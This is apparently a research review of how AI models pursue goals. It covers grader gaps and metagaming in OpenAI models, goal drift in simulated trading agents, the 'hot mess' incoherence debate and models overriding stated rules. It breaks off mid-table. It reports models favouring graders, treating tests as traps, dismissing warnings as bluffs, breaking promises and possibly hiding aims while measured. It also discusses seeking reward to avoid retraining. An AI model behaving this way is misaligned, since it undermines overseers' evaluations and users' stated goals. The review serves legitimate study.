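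Reasoning about what a task is really testing does not always make a model side with the grader. A short label added to the prompt tends to prompt this kind of reasoning. Without the label, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons where the preferences were in the user's message. With the label, it favoured the other side by 9 and 5 points. In some chains of thought, GPT-5.5 treated the stated preference as a trap and chose the other side. A model that does this may still be choosing the answer it expects the test's real judge to prefer.

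The prompt version also failed to reproduce the rise over o3's training. When the preferences were in the system or developer prompt, the early checkpoint had larger grader gaps than the late one. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mainly to metagaming, and partly to the late checkpoint following instructions less well in general. They also argue that the prompt version must be unreliable because they expect reward-seeking to increase with training, but this argument is circular on its own, since that increase is what they set out to test. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a better reason to distrust the prompt version, because a measure that one short label can turn from positive to negative is a poor guide to a stable tendency.

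Højmark and colleagues had to revise their fine-tuning documents and training method repeatedly before the results became reliable, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the method failed. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, so the results may not apply well to agents that work for hours.

### An end or a means

A model could seek a high score as an end in itself, which researchers call terminal reward-seeking. Another model could seek a high score to protect some other goal, for instance because a low score might lead developers to retrain it, which is instrumental reward-seeking. The grader gap is the same in both cases because both models do what they believe the grader rewards.

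Contributors to the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagree about the late o3 checkpoint's motive. One argues that a model protecting a hidden long-term goal would avoid following such an obvious hint, because doing so would reveal its misbehaviour. This contributor concludes that the checkpoint is probably close to a model that wants only the reward for its current task. Another replies that the checkpoint had not yet been through safety training, so it had little reason to avoid revealing misbehaviour. Its reasoning was also so convoluted, with repeated guesses about what the testers wanted it to think, that a reader could find support for almost any motive.

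In principle, experimenters could distinguish the two motives by changing what the score can affect. If a model believed that a grader's verdict would never again influence its training or deployment, a terminal reward-seeker would still try to please the grader, but an instrumental one would have no reason to. The late checkpoint readily dismissed warnings as bluffs, which suggests that a statement in the prompt would not be enough to convince the model.

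## How fully and how steadily agents pursue a goal they are given

An agent that takes on the user's goal may still use only part of its ability, drift towards a different goal over a long task, or succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. An agent that explicitly pursues the goal has little reason to do any of these things, so researchers measure these failures as signs that something other than the goal is shaping the agent's behavior.

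### Comparing an agent with its own abilities

A poor result can come from weak ability or from weak pursuit of the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first testing what a model can do. They have the model carry out parts of a task on their own, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every part that well. They then compare the simulated result with the model's real one:

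$$\text{GD} = \frac{A - B}{C - B}$$

Here $A$ is the model's actual average result, $B$ is the average result of acting at random, and $C$ is the best average result an agent with the model's abilities could get. A goal-directedness (GD) of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model is given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can reason freely before each action and measure any block any number of times. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres after one measurement and 0.4 after averaging four, so the model should measure repeatedly to find the two tallest blocks.

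In a separate test, the model only has to find the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. The simulation adds errors drawn from this record to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, then builds a tower from the two blocks that now seem tallest. It does this 10,000 times to find the average height the model could have reached.

Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 centimetres high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 16 centimetres on average. If the simulated towers average 17.8 centimetres and the model's real towers average 16.9, its goal-directedness is (16.9 − 16) / (17.8 − 16), or 0.5. If a model measures badly, its simulated towers might average only 17 centimetres. If its real towers also average 17, it scores 1, even though the best possible tower is 18 centimetres high.

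### Where the effort goes missing

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell clearly short of full goal-directedness. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall somewhat short on the tower task.

Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model measured a block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers.

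A model's ability often did not match its goal-directedness. In another task, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible and then build them, while the environment sometimes replaced an action with a random one or interrupted with text from Wikipedia. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, which lowered their goal-directedness scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes, but they built about as well in the full task as when they only had to build.

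The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, and that order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests a fairly stable difference between models. The length of the conversations does not fully explain the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task, even though the text was at least as long.

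Encouragement helped a little. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" produced taller towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter produced shorter ones, especially with five blocks. But the encouraged model still did much worse than its measured abilities allowed.

A trained tendency to finish quickly would explain most of this. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short and complete tasks promptly. But a model could instead be explicitly weighing two goals, a tall tower and a short conversation. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could vary how much each centimetre of height is worth and see whether the number of measurements changes too. The encouraging prompt is a crude version of this test, and the model responded to it only partly.

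If a model cuts corners in the separate tests as well as in the whole task, its measured ability will be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. A score of 1 therefore shows only that the model tried as hard on the whole task as on the parts. The score would be too low if a model didn't understand how the parts fit together. The transcripts suggest that this was rare, although some models needed a reminder that their first arrangement might not be the best.

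Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, so there are no systematic results for these models. The scores therefore don't show whether reinforcement learning on reasoning, or longer deliberation, closes the gap. They also include no models released after early 2025. The maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B are more recent and use a reasoning model, but they compare its moves with the best possible route rather than with what the model is capable of.

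### Profit against emissions

The block tasks are short, so they give little evidence about whether an agent holds on to a goal for long. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, study goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. Their agent manages the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. Its goal, set in the system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the context), is either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Every simulated quarter, the agent receives new prices and buys and sells shares. Each share suits only one of the two goals, so the agent can't serve both.

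Other messages push the agent towards the goal it was not given, though none instructs it to change its goal. An agent told to cut emissions reads that rival funds are earning more, and gets emails from unhappy stakeholders who want higher profits. It also has to deal with distracting technical questions. Once it buys the wrong shares, it sees news articles praising the fund's strategy.

Arike and colleagues compare each run with one in which the same agent faces no pressure. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its available money into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. They ran each condition 20 times with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

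When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other reduced drift significantly for every model. The addition helped the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, more than the two weaker ones. All four models drifted at least a little, but the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

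In another version, the agents first had to pursue the other goal as a temporary means, for instance making money until the fund was big enough, and then switch back on their own. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. Some of this drift came from inaction, such as failing to sell shares they had bought for the temporary goal.

Arike and colleagues found that drift was correlated with pattern-matching, which became stronger as the context grew. An agent that has bought oil shares in 20 quarters has 20 examples of that choice in its context. Its trained tendency to continue the patterns in a text can lead it to buy them again. The result looks like a habit, although the weights did not change during the run. Unlike the cached values in reinforcement learning, this pattern can form without any reward.

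### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Told to maximise profit and put under the same kinds of pressure for 30 quarters, these models hardly drifted. The system prompt was even more explicit than the one Arike and colleagues used, which may account for some of the improvement. But GPT-4o mini still drifted with the new prompt, so the newer models really were steadier.

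The newer models were much less steady when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted over 30 quarters and had each newer model continue it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both answering without a chain of thought, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reasoned before acting resisted it more. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it.

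In the hardest takeover, models replaced GPT-4o mini after it had spent 32 quarters minimising emissions as a temporary goal and ten more in which it should have been maximising profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got rid of the drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares they had inherited, even though the system prompt told them to use the whole budget.

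The most direct evidence on deliberation comes from comparing the same model with and without reasoning. After the model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the experimenters changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions. This resembles outcome revaluation, because the prompt changes which outcome counts as success while the rest of the context still supports the old choices. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted it when reasoning was turned on. Reasoning is a setting on this model, so the difference should come from deliberation rather than further training.

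However, nobody told the model that the prompt had changed, so reasoning may have helped mainly by making it reread its instructions. The GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Flash switched immediately, and Gemini did so even without reasoning. In a shorter version of the switch from the temporary goal, reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some apparent drift is misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini fell short of its goal when the system prompt did not say that shares already held counted towards the budget, but followed the goal consistently when the prompt included this. Strict obedience to the system prompt does not explain resistance to drift. Menon and colleagues asked the models for profit in the system prompt and then for low emissions in a user message. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, yet drifted more in the trading runs. The trading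 results may not carry over to other work, because inherited context had a different effect in a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients ahead of sicker ones.

### When the competing goal comes from training

Values instilled in training can also cause drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents readily broke instructions that went against these values but resisted pressure to abandon the values. Violations tended to increase over time, particularly when code comments contained arguments for the conflicting value. The trading agents studied by Arike and colleagues drifted in both directions, but more from the profit goal to the emissions goal than the reverse, which could be a similar effect.

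An agent that gradually stops following an instruction to skip security checks has drifted from the goal in its prompt, but it may be pursuing security quite consistently. Drift scores measure how closely an agent keeps to the goal it was given, so this agent would score as unsteady. Such scores therefore cannot show that an agent lacks a goal.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An agent with a stable goal of its own should go wrong in the same way each time, and an agent with no stable goal should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to classify errors. They give a model the same task many times and split its average squared error into two parts:

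$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Error is the squared bias plus the variance, and incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 5. A model that always answers 7 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its error is 4 and its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and 7 the other half has a bias of 0 and a variance of 4, so its error is 4 and its incoherence is 1. A model that answers 5 or 9 equally often has a bias of 2 and a variance of 4, so its error is 8 and its incoherence is 0.5.

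For programming, Hägele and colleagues had each model make 30 attempts at every task in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and recorded which automatic tests its code passed. If a model passes a particular test with probability $p$, its error on that test is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore $p$, the chance that the model would pass the test if it tried again. Across all the tests for one task, incoherence is the share of failed tests that we would expect the model to pass on a second attempt. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related split based on the probabilities of the answers.

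On a single test, a model's incoherence rises as it fails less often, from 0.1 when it fails 90 per cent of the time to 0.9 when it fails 10 per cent of the time. Across many tests, a model's failure rate cannot be inferred from its incoherence, because tests that it always passes add nothing to either the variance or the error.

### Reasoning length, size and repeated attempts

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included SWE-bench, MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). The table shows the main comparisons.

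| Comparison | Performance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that take longer reasoning, against questions that take less | Usually worse | Higher |
| Longer attempts against shorter attempts at the same question | About the same | Much higher |
| Larger reasoning budget against smaller, same model | Better | Slightly lower, except in Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Larger Qwen3 models against smaller, easy questions | Better | Lower |
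| Larger Qwen3 models against smaller, hardest questions | Better | Level or higher, with much noise |
| Average of several attempts against one attempt | Better | Lower |

The models became slightly more consistent with a larger reasoning budget, the opposite of the result in the first two rows. This is the only row in which the experimenters set the amount of deliberation while keeping the model and the questions the same. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to notice and correct its errors, though the developers do not publish how the budgets work.

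Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. With $E$ attempts, the variance falls to $1/E$ of its original value and the bias stays the same. The model that answers 5 or 9 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4. Averaging four attempts lowers its variance from 4 to 1 and its incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA, using up to 32 attempts per average.

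The pattern for model size was less consistent. Gemma 3 resembled Qwen3 on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not. Hägele and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which one small group ranked companies, animals, famous people and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measures people's impressions of very different things, so it adds little to the experiments.

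### Small networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues studied goal pursuit in a setting they fully controlled. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to copy a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions by repeatedly taking a small step in the steepest downward direction. The networks were trained on 20,000 of the program's paths to predict each step, and then had to find the lowest point by following their own predictions for 2,048 steps.

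Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point. As size increased, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so most of the remaining error was variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the training data contained only one objective, and the networks could not have learned a wrong one. A small network that stops in the wrong place probably cannot follow the path, so its bias is not evidence of a different aim. The networks also always chose the most likely next digit, so the scatter came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

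### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that the failures of capable AI systems on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained them to have. In a summary published alongside the study, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about mistakes in what training rewards, because a model could still consistently pursue a badly chosen training goal.

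The study gives two theoretical reasons to expect such accidents. The first is that a language model moves from state to state as it writes, and hardly any possible systems of this kind steadily optimise a fixed objective. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers with an argument from Claude Opus 4.5 that hardly any of these systems write grammatical English either, yet language models do, because training searches for useful behaviour instead of picking systems at random. One of the study's authors accepts this in the comments and adds that the open question is whether training produces good optimisers before or after it produces the right objective.

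The other reason is that random errors build up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them. But consistent errors build up faster. Suppose each step adds a constant error of 0.1 and an independent random error with a variance of 1. After one step, the squared bias is 0.01 and nearly all the error is variance. After 100 steps, the constant errors add up to 10, which gives a squared bias of 100. The variance is also 100, so incoherence has fallen to 0.5. For incoherence to rise with length, early random errors have to change what happens later, as when an agent misreads a bug at the start and spends the rest of the task fixing the wrong file. This may well happen, but the measurements do not show it.

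### Does longer reasoning cause incoherence?

Longer reasoning may simply be a sign of a harder question. One commenter on RobertM's post calls the main result trivial for this reason, since everyone makes more mistakes on hard tasks and mistakes count as variance. But harder questions do not automatically produce more incoherent errors by this measure. When a model's chance of passing a test falls from 90 to 50 per cent, its incoherence on that test falls too. The increase that Hägele and colleagues found is therefore evidence about how models fail.

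Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. The extra variation would then come from the question and be weak evidence about the model. A model may also write more on attempts where it is already confused, so that confusion causes both the length and the scattered answers.

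If longer reasoning itself made answers less consistent, larger reasoning budgets should have increased incoherence, but in most models they reduced it slightly. That fits better with length being a symptom of confusion. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that making a model reason longer would make it pursue its goal less steadily.

### Does scatter show the absence of a goal?

RobertM objects mainly to the word "incoherence". By the study's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the study overstates how often larger models were more incoherent. In Gemma 3, for example, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

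In the discussion of RobertM's post, the researchers who ran the study partly agree with it. They admit that the term "coherence" caused confusion and that they overstated in places what the results mean for very capable AI. They have since renamed the measure "error-incoherence" and revised their summary to describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They maintain that the result for longer tasks is robust, and argue that scaling trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do.

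Renaming the measure doesn't settle whether bias corresponds to a wrong goal and variance to a missing one. A model that always misremembers the same date has a bias but no wrong goal. A model can also pursue one goal and still give varied answers. Another commenter points out that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random in the right proportions. A model that aims to please its grader might also guess differently each time about what the grader wants, as some of OpenAI's models did in the tests for reward-seeking, and so give different answers.

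A third commenter defends the link between variance and goals. An agent that is very good at reaching outcomes but has the wrong objective would usually know the best action for that objective and take it every time. Its failures would be consistent, so highly varied failures are some evidence against such an agent. This is reasonable for the tasks in the study, but these are exam questions and bug fixes, where the right answer and the rewarded answer are usually the same. Hägele and colleagues say they don't think their tasks involved any meaningful mismatch between the two.

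When training rewards something other than the intended behavior, failures can become more consistent. In the promise-breaking experiment, when the grader rewarded finishing the task, the share of broken promises rose from 40 per cent in the early o3 checkpoint to 87 per cent in the late one. If we count a kept promise as the right answer and treat the attempts as repetitions of one test, incoherence fell from 0.60 to 0.13. This is a single test on a model that had not yet had safety training, but it shows that reinforcement learning can turn an occasional failure into a regular one.

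RobertM also complains that the study ignores models that hide their aims. A co-author of the study replies that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. In an exchange with another commenter, RobertM suggests that a deceptive model could look incoherent but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. Both can be right, because the measure classifies only failures that occur during testing.

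### Why agents lose the goal

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence covers three problems with different remedies. An agent may lose track of its goal as the context grows, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation but choose wrongly because its values are faulty. The post predicts that losing track of the goal causes most of the increase in incoherence with length. The trading agents' drift is close to this problem, while the models that measured each block once and started building failed to look for information.

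The post proposes a way to identify which problem caused a given failure, but reports no results. Experimenters would rerun a failed attempt and repeat the goal just before the agent's decisive action. If the agent now acts correctly, it had lost track of the goal. If not, they would offer it an explicit chance to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would be the best candidates for a wrong goal. An agent that lacks the skill would also keep failing, so experimenters would need to test its abilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues did.

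## How models respond when rules change

An agent can keep its goal and still fail because the rules it learned no longer apply. Sometimes the change is stated, as when a user adds an unusual condition to a familiar problem, and the agent only has to act on what it has read. When the change is unstated, as when a tool stops working without warning, the agent has to infer it from the results of its own actions.

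### Overriding a stated condition

In the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, each mature pair of rabbits produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the first pair permanently infertile, so there is only ever one pair. A non-reasoning model gave that answer. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and worked out the usual sequence.

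The puzzle belongs to ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 questions that look like familiar ones but have different answers. In 84 of them, a new condition changes a problem from the AIME competition or from MATH500, another set of maths problems. The other 80 are variants of ten classic puzzles, most of them made trivial by the change. Four of the models could answer with or without reasoning, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

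| Model | AIME, changed: without / with reasoning | MATH500, changed: without / with reasoning | Puzzles: without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43 / 30 | 47 / 31 | 68 / 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43 / 21 | 54 / 23 | 65 / 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 / 47 | 36 / 32 | 73 / 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 / 46 | 50 / 48 | 66 / 66 |

Reasoning clearly hurt both Qwen3 models, and it hurt Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the puzzles. The margins of error on the maths problems are roughly 5 to 8 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

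Qwen3-32B took in the condition in most of its attempts at the puzzles but still often failed. Jang and colleagues had a language model judge, from the opening paragraphs of each answer, whether Qwen3-32B had taken in the condition. It had done so in 84 per cent of attempts without reasoning and 96 per cent with reasoning. Among those attempts, the share of right answers fell from 74 per cent without reasoning to 38 per cent with it.

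Jang and colleagues also cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after a set number of tokens and made it answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the changed and original AIME questions.

| Token limit | Changed questions | Original questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51 | 29 |
| 6,000 | 40 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 57 |
| None | 30 | 73 |

More reasoning helped the model with the original questions and hurt it with the changed ones. One reason is that the changed questions were easier, as the scores at 2,000 tokens show. When a plain reading leads to a short solution, further reasoning mainly gives the model chances to abandon it. Longer reasoning can help when a changed rule makes the problem harder. It helped the distilled models with sums in base 7, when a single opening word prompted them to double-check their work.

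Overriding a condition can be a reasonable guess about what the user meant rather than a habit. Someone who types a famous puzzle with one word wrong probably wants the famous puzzle solved, and some chains of thought mentioned a suspected typo. But this doesn't justify every override. One model treated the statement that a puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem as a typo, and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

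To deal with this suspicion, Jang and colleagues added a note saying that the question contained no typing errors and that the model must follow it. The best of three versions raised Qwen3-32B's score on the changed AIME questions from 30 to 43 per cent, matching its score without reasoning. On the changed MATH500 questions, it raised the score from 31 to 41 per cent, still short of the 47 per cent without reasoning. Jang and colleagues stress that the model still fell back on familiar solutions, but the size of the improvement suggests that doubts about the user's wording caused a good part of the problem. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions cover only maths and puzzles.

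### Familiar games in disguise

If models depend on familiar wording, they should play a familiar game badly when its description changes. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested this with reworded versions of tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the nine numbers fit into a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the players choose from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30. Another turns the sums into a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

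Each model played 100 games of each version against a program that plays perfectly. Rada and Lisý counted how often each model chose a best move, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. The table compares the ordinary game with the version that uses the numbers 6 to 14.

| Model | Ordinary game | Numbers 6 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
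| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Two models played worse when the game was disguised, but three played slightly better. The river story made two others, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, play worse. No disguise hurt every model, although the models wrote more per move as the disguises became harder.

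The models might have played well by recognising tic-tac-toe and recalling how to play it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in 92 per cent of its reasoning summaries when the numbers ran from 1 to 9, but in only 26 per cent when they ran from 6 to 14. It still played almost perfectly with the higher numbers, so it probably worked out at least some of its moves from the rules as described. But a model can recognise a game without naming it, so it may have recognised tic-tac-toe in more than 26 per cent of cases.

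These results don't conflict with those of Jang and colleagues, because Rada and Lisý changed the game's description but not its rules. A good strategy for tic-tac-toe still works once the model has translated the position, whereas the usual method for the Fibonacci puzzle gives the wrong answer if the rabbits are infertile. A version of tic-tac-toe in which three in a row loses would be closer to Jang and colleagues' test, because a model that recognised the game and played its usual strategy would lose.

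### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

When a rule changes without notice, an agent's own experience can mislead it. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey models that learn from their context while their weights stay fixed. They point out that more experience usually provides better evidence only while the environment stays the same. After a change, old results in the context can point to the wrong action, but they can become useful again if the earlier conditions return.

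The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, measures how people cope with such changes. The player sees four reference cards showing symbols that differ in colour, shape and number. They match each new card to one of the four and learn only whether the match was right. If the hidden rule is colour, a card with two red stars belongs with the red reference card, even if the shapes differ. After a run of correct matches, usually ten, the rule changes without warning. A player who keeps sorting by the old rule makes perseverative errors. Other errors, such as trying a third rule that is also wrong, are non-perseverative.

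Studies of language models on this test seem to disagree. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that six open-weight models sorted only 27 to 44 per cent of cards correctly, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for people in earlier research. Perseverative errors made up 31 to 50 per cent of all responses and did not become rarer as a model gained experience with the new rule. Accuracy fell as the conversation went on. The larger Llama and Qwen models did no better than the smaller ones.

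Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, reached the opposite conclusion about three models that process images and text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, tested five models against 120 people, and four of the models did better. Yet those four made more perseverative errors than other errors, whereas the people did the reverse. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave the test to ten models from 2025 and to 11 people.

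| Study | Models | How the models answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 (all 2024) | Text, without reasoning | Well below people |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (all 2024) | Text or images, without reasoning | Close to zero |
| Hao and colleagues | The same three | Text or images, reasoning step by step | Human level in text; lower with images for two of the three |
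| Li and colleagues | The same three, R1 (January 2025) and o4-mini (April 2025) | Text, with a record of earlier choices and results | Four above people, R1 level with them |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and eight others (all 2025) | Text or images, with reasoning | Best models match or exceed people in text; weaker with images |

### Why the card-sorting results disagree

Whether models reason before answering accounts for most of the disagreement. Hao and colleagues ran each model ten times, with 64 cards per run, and counted a rule as completed when the model sorted ten cards in a row correctly. The three models completed between 0.3 and 0.5 rules on average when they were given text descriptions of the cards and told to answer directly. When told to reason step by step first, they completed between 4.6 and 5.0, compared with 4.7 for people. The weights were the same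 in both conditions, so this is strong evidence that deliberation caused the improvement.

Reasoning also greatly reduced severe perseveration. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed one rule in half of its text runs and none in the others. It averaged 15.9 perseverative errors per run, but such errors are possible only after a rule has changed, so the runs with a change must have averaged about 32. In those runs, the model kept using the old rule for most of the remaining cards. With reasoning, it went through five rule changes in every run and averaged only 6.3 perseverative errors per run.

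De Langis and colleagues left out reasoning models and did not ask the others to reason, because people taking the test have to respond in about a second. Their results therefore describe how these models respond without deliberation. The models were also smaller than the ones Hao and colleagues tested, but those larger models also failed when they had to answer directly.

Some models also do worse when the input is images instead of text. When reasoning, GPT-4o completed 2.5 rules with images and 4.6 with text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. Haznitrama and colleagues also found lower scores with images, though the people in their study did about equally well with both. In the weaker models, most errors with images came after the model had found the right rule and then drifted away from it or returned to one that the feedback had ruled out. Automatic notes restating the current guess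 and the feedback helped somewhat, which suggests that the models had trouble keeping track of evidence they already had.

Familiarity with a famous test doesn't seem to explain the high scores. Hao and colleagues disguised the cards as alien planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons, and the results were much the same. As with tic-tac-toe, the disguise kept the test's structure, so a model could still have recognised the test.

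The high share of perseverative errors that Li and colleagues found is weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because even an ideal player makes them. After an unannounced rule change, the player has no reason to drop the old rule until it fails, so the first error is always perseverative. Two rules then remain, and the player picks the wrong one half the time. An ideal player therefore makes one perseverative error and, on average, half a non-perseverative error per change. By the same reasoning, about five of the 6.3 perseverative errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made when reasoning were unavoidable.

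A model that plays almost perfectly should therefore make more perseverative than non-perseverative errors, as the four best models in Li's study did. People and R1 made more non-perseverative errors because they were less consistent. A better measure of habit would count only the errors a player makes by using the old rule after it has failed once.

R1's result also shows that training on reasoning does not guarantee a better score. R1 only matched the human participants, while o4-mini, another reasoning model, was among the best players. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are not reasoning models, did better than R1. So the card-sorting studies support an effect of deliberation, but they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning on reasoning, since none of them compares a model before and after that training.

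### Tools that stop working

Card sorting has a known structure, and the instructions in several of these studies warned that the rule would change. An agent at work may have dozens of tools and no such warning. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of five tools for scheduling meetings. These tools all did the same job and differed only in their names and descriptions, but only one group worked at any time. Calls to the other groups returned only a failure message. Some tasks also required information from other tools.

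Group A worked for the first 15 turns, then group B worked instead, without notice. After turn 40, Ye saved the session and continued it in three copies. In one, group A started working again. In another, the previously useless group C started working. In the third, group B kept working, which shows how the agent would have behaved without another change. Ye later split each copy in three in the same way.

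Ye measured accuracy by the share of an agent's calls that went to the working group after each change. Multiplying these shares over $K$ periods gives the overall score:

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

An agent that sends 80 per cent of its calls to the working group in one period and 50 per cent in the next scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Ye also recorded how often an agent followed a single routine, calling the same combination of groups on every turn of a period. The table gives the results for four models. The last two columns show how often the agent left out group C altogether when C was the working group. The agent had never seen C work before. The prompt in the table was an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure.

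| Model | Periods with a single routine | Accuracy | Accuracy with prompt | Working group left out | Left out, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
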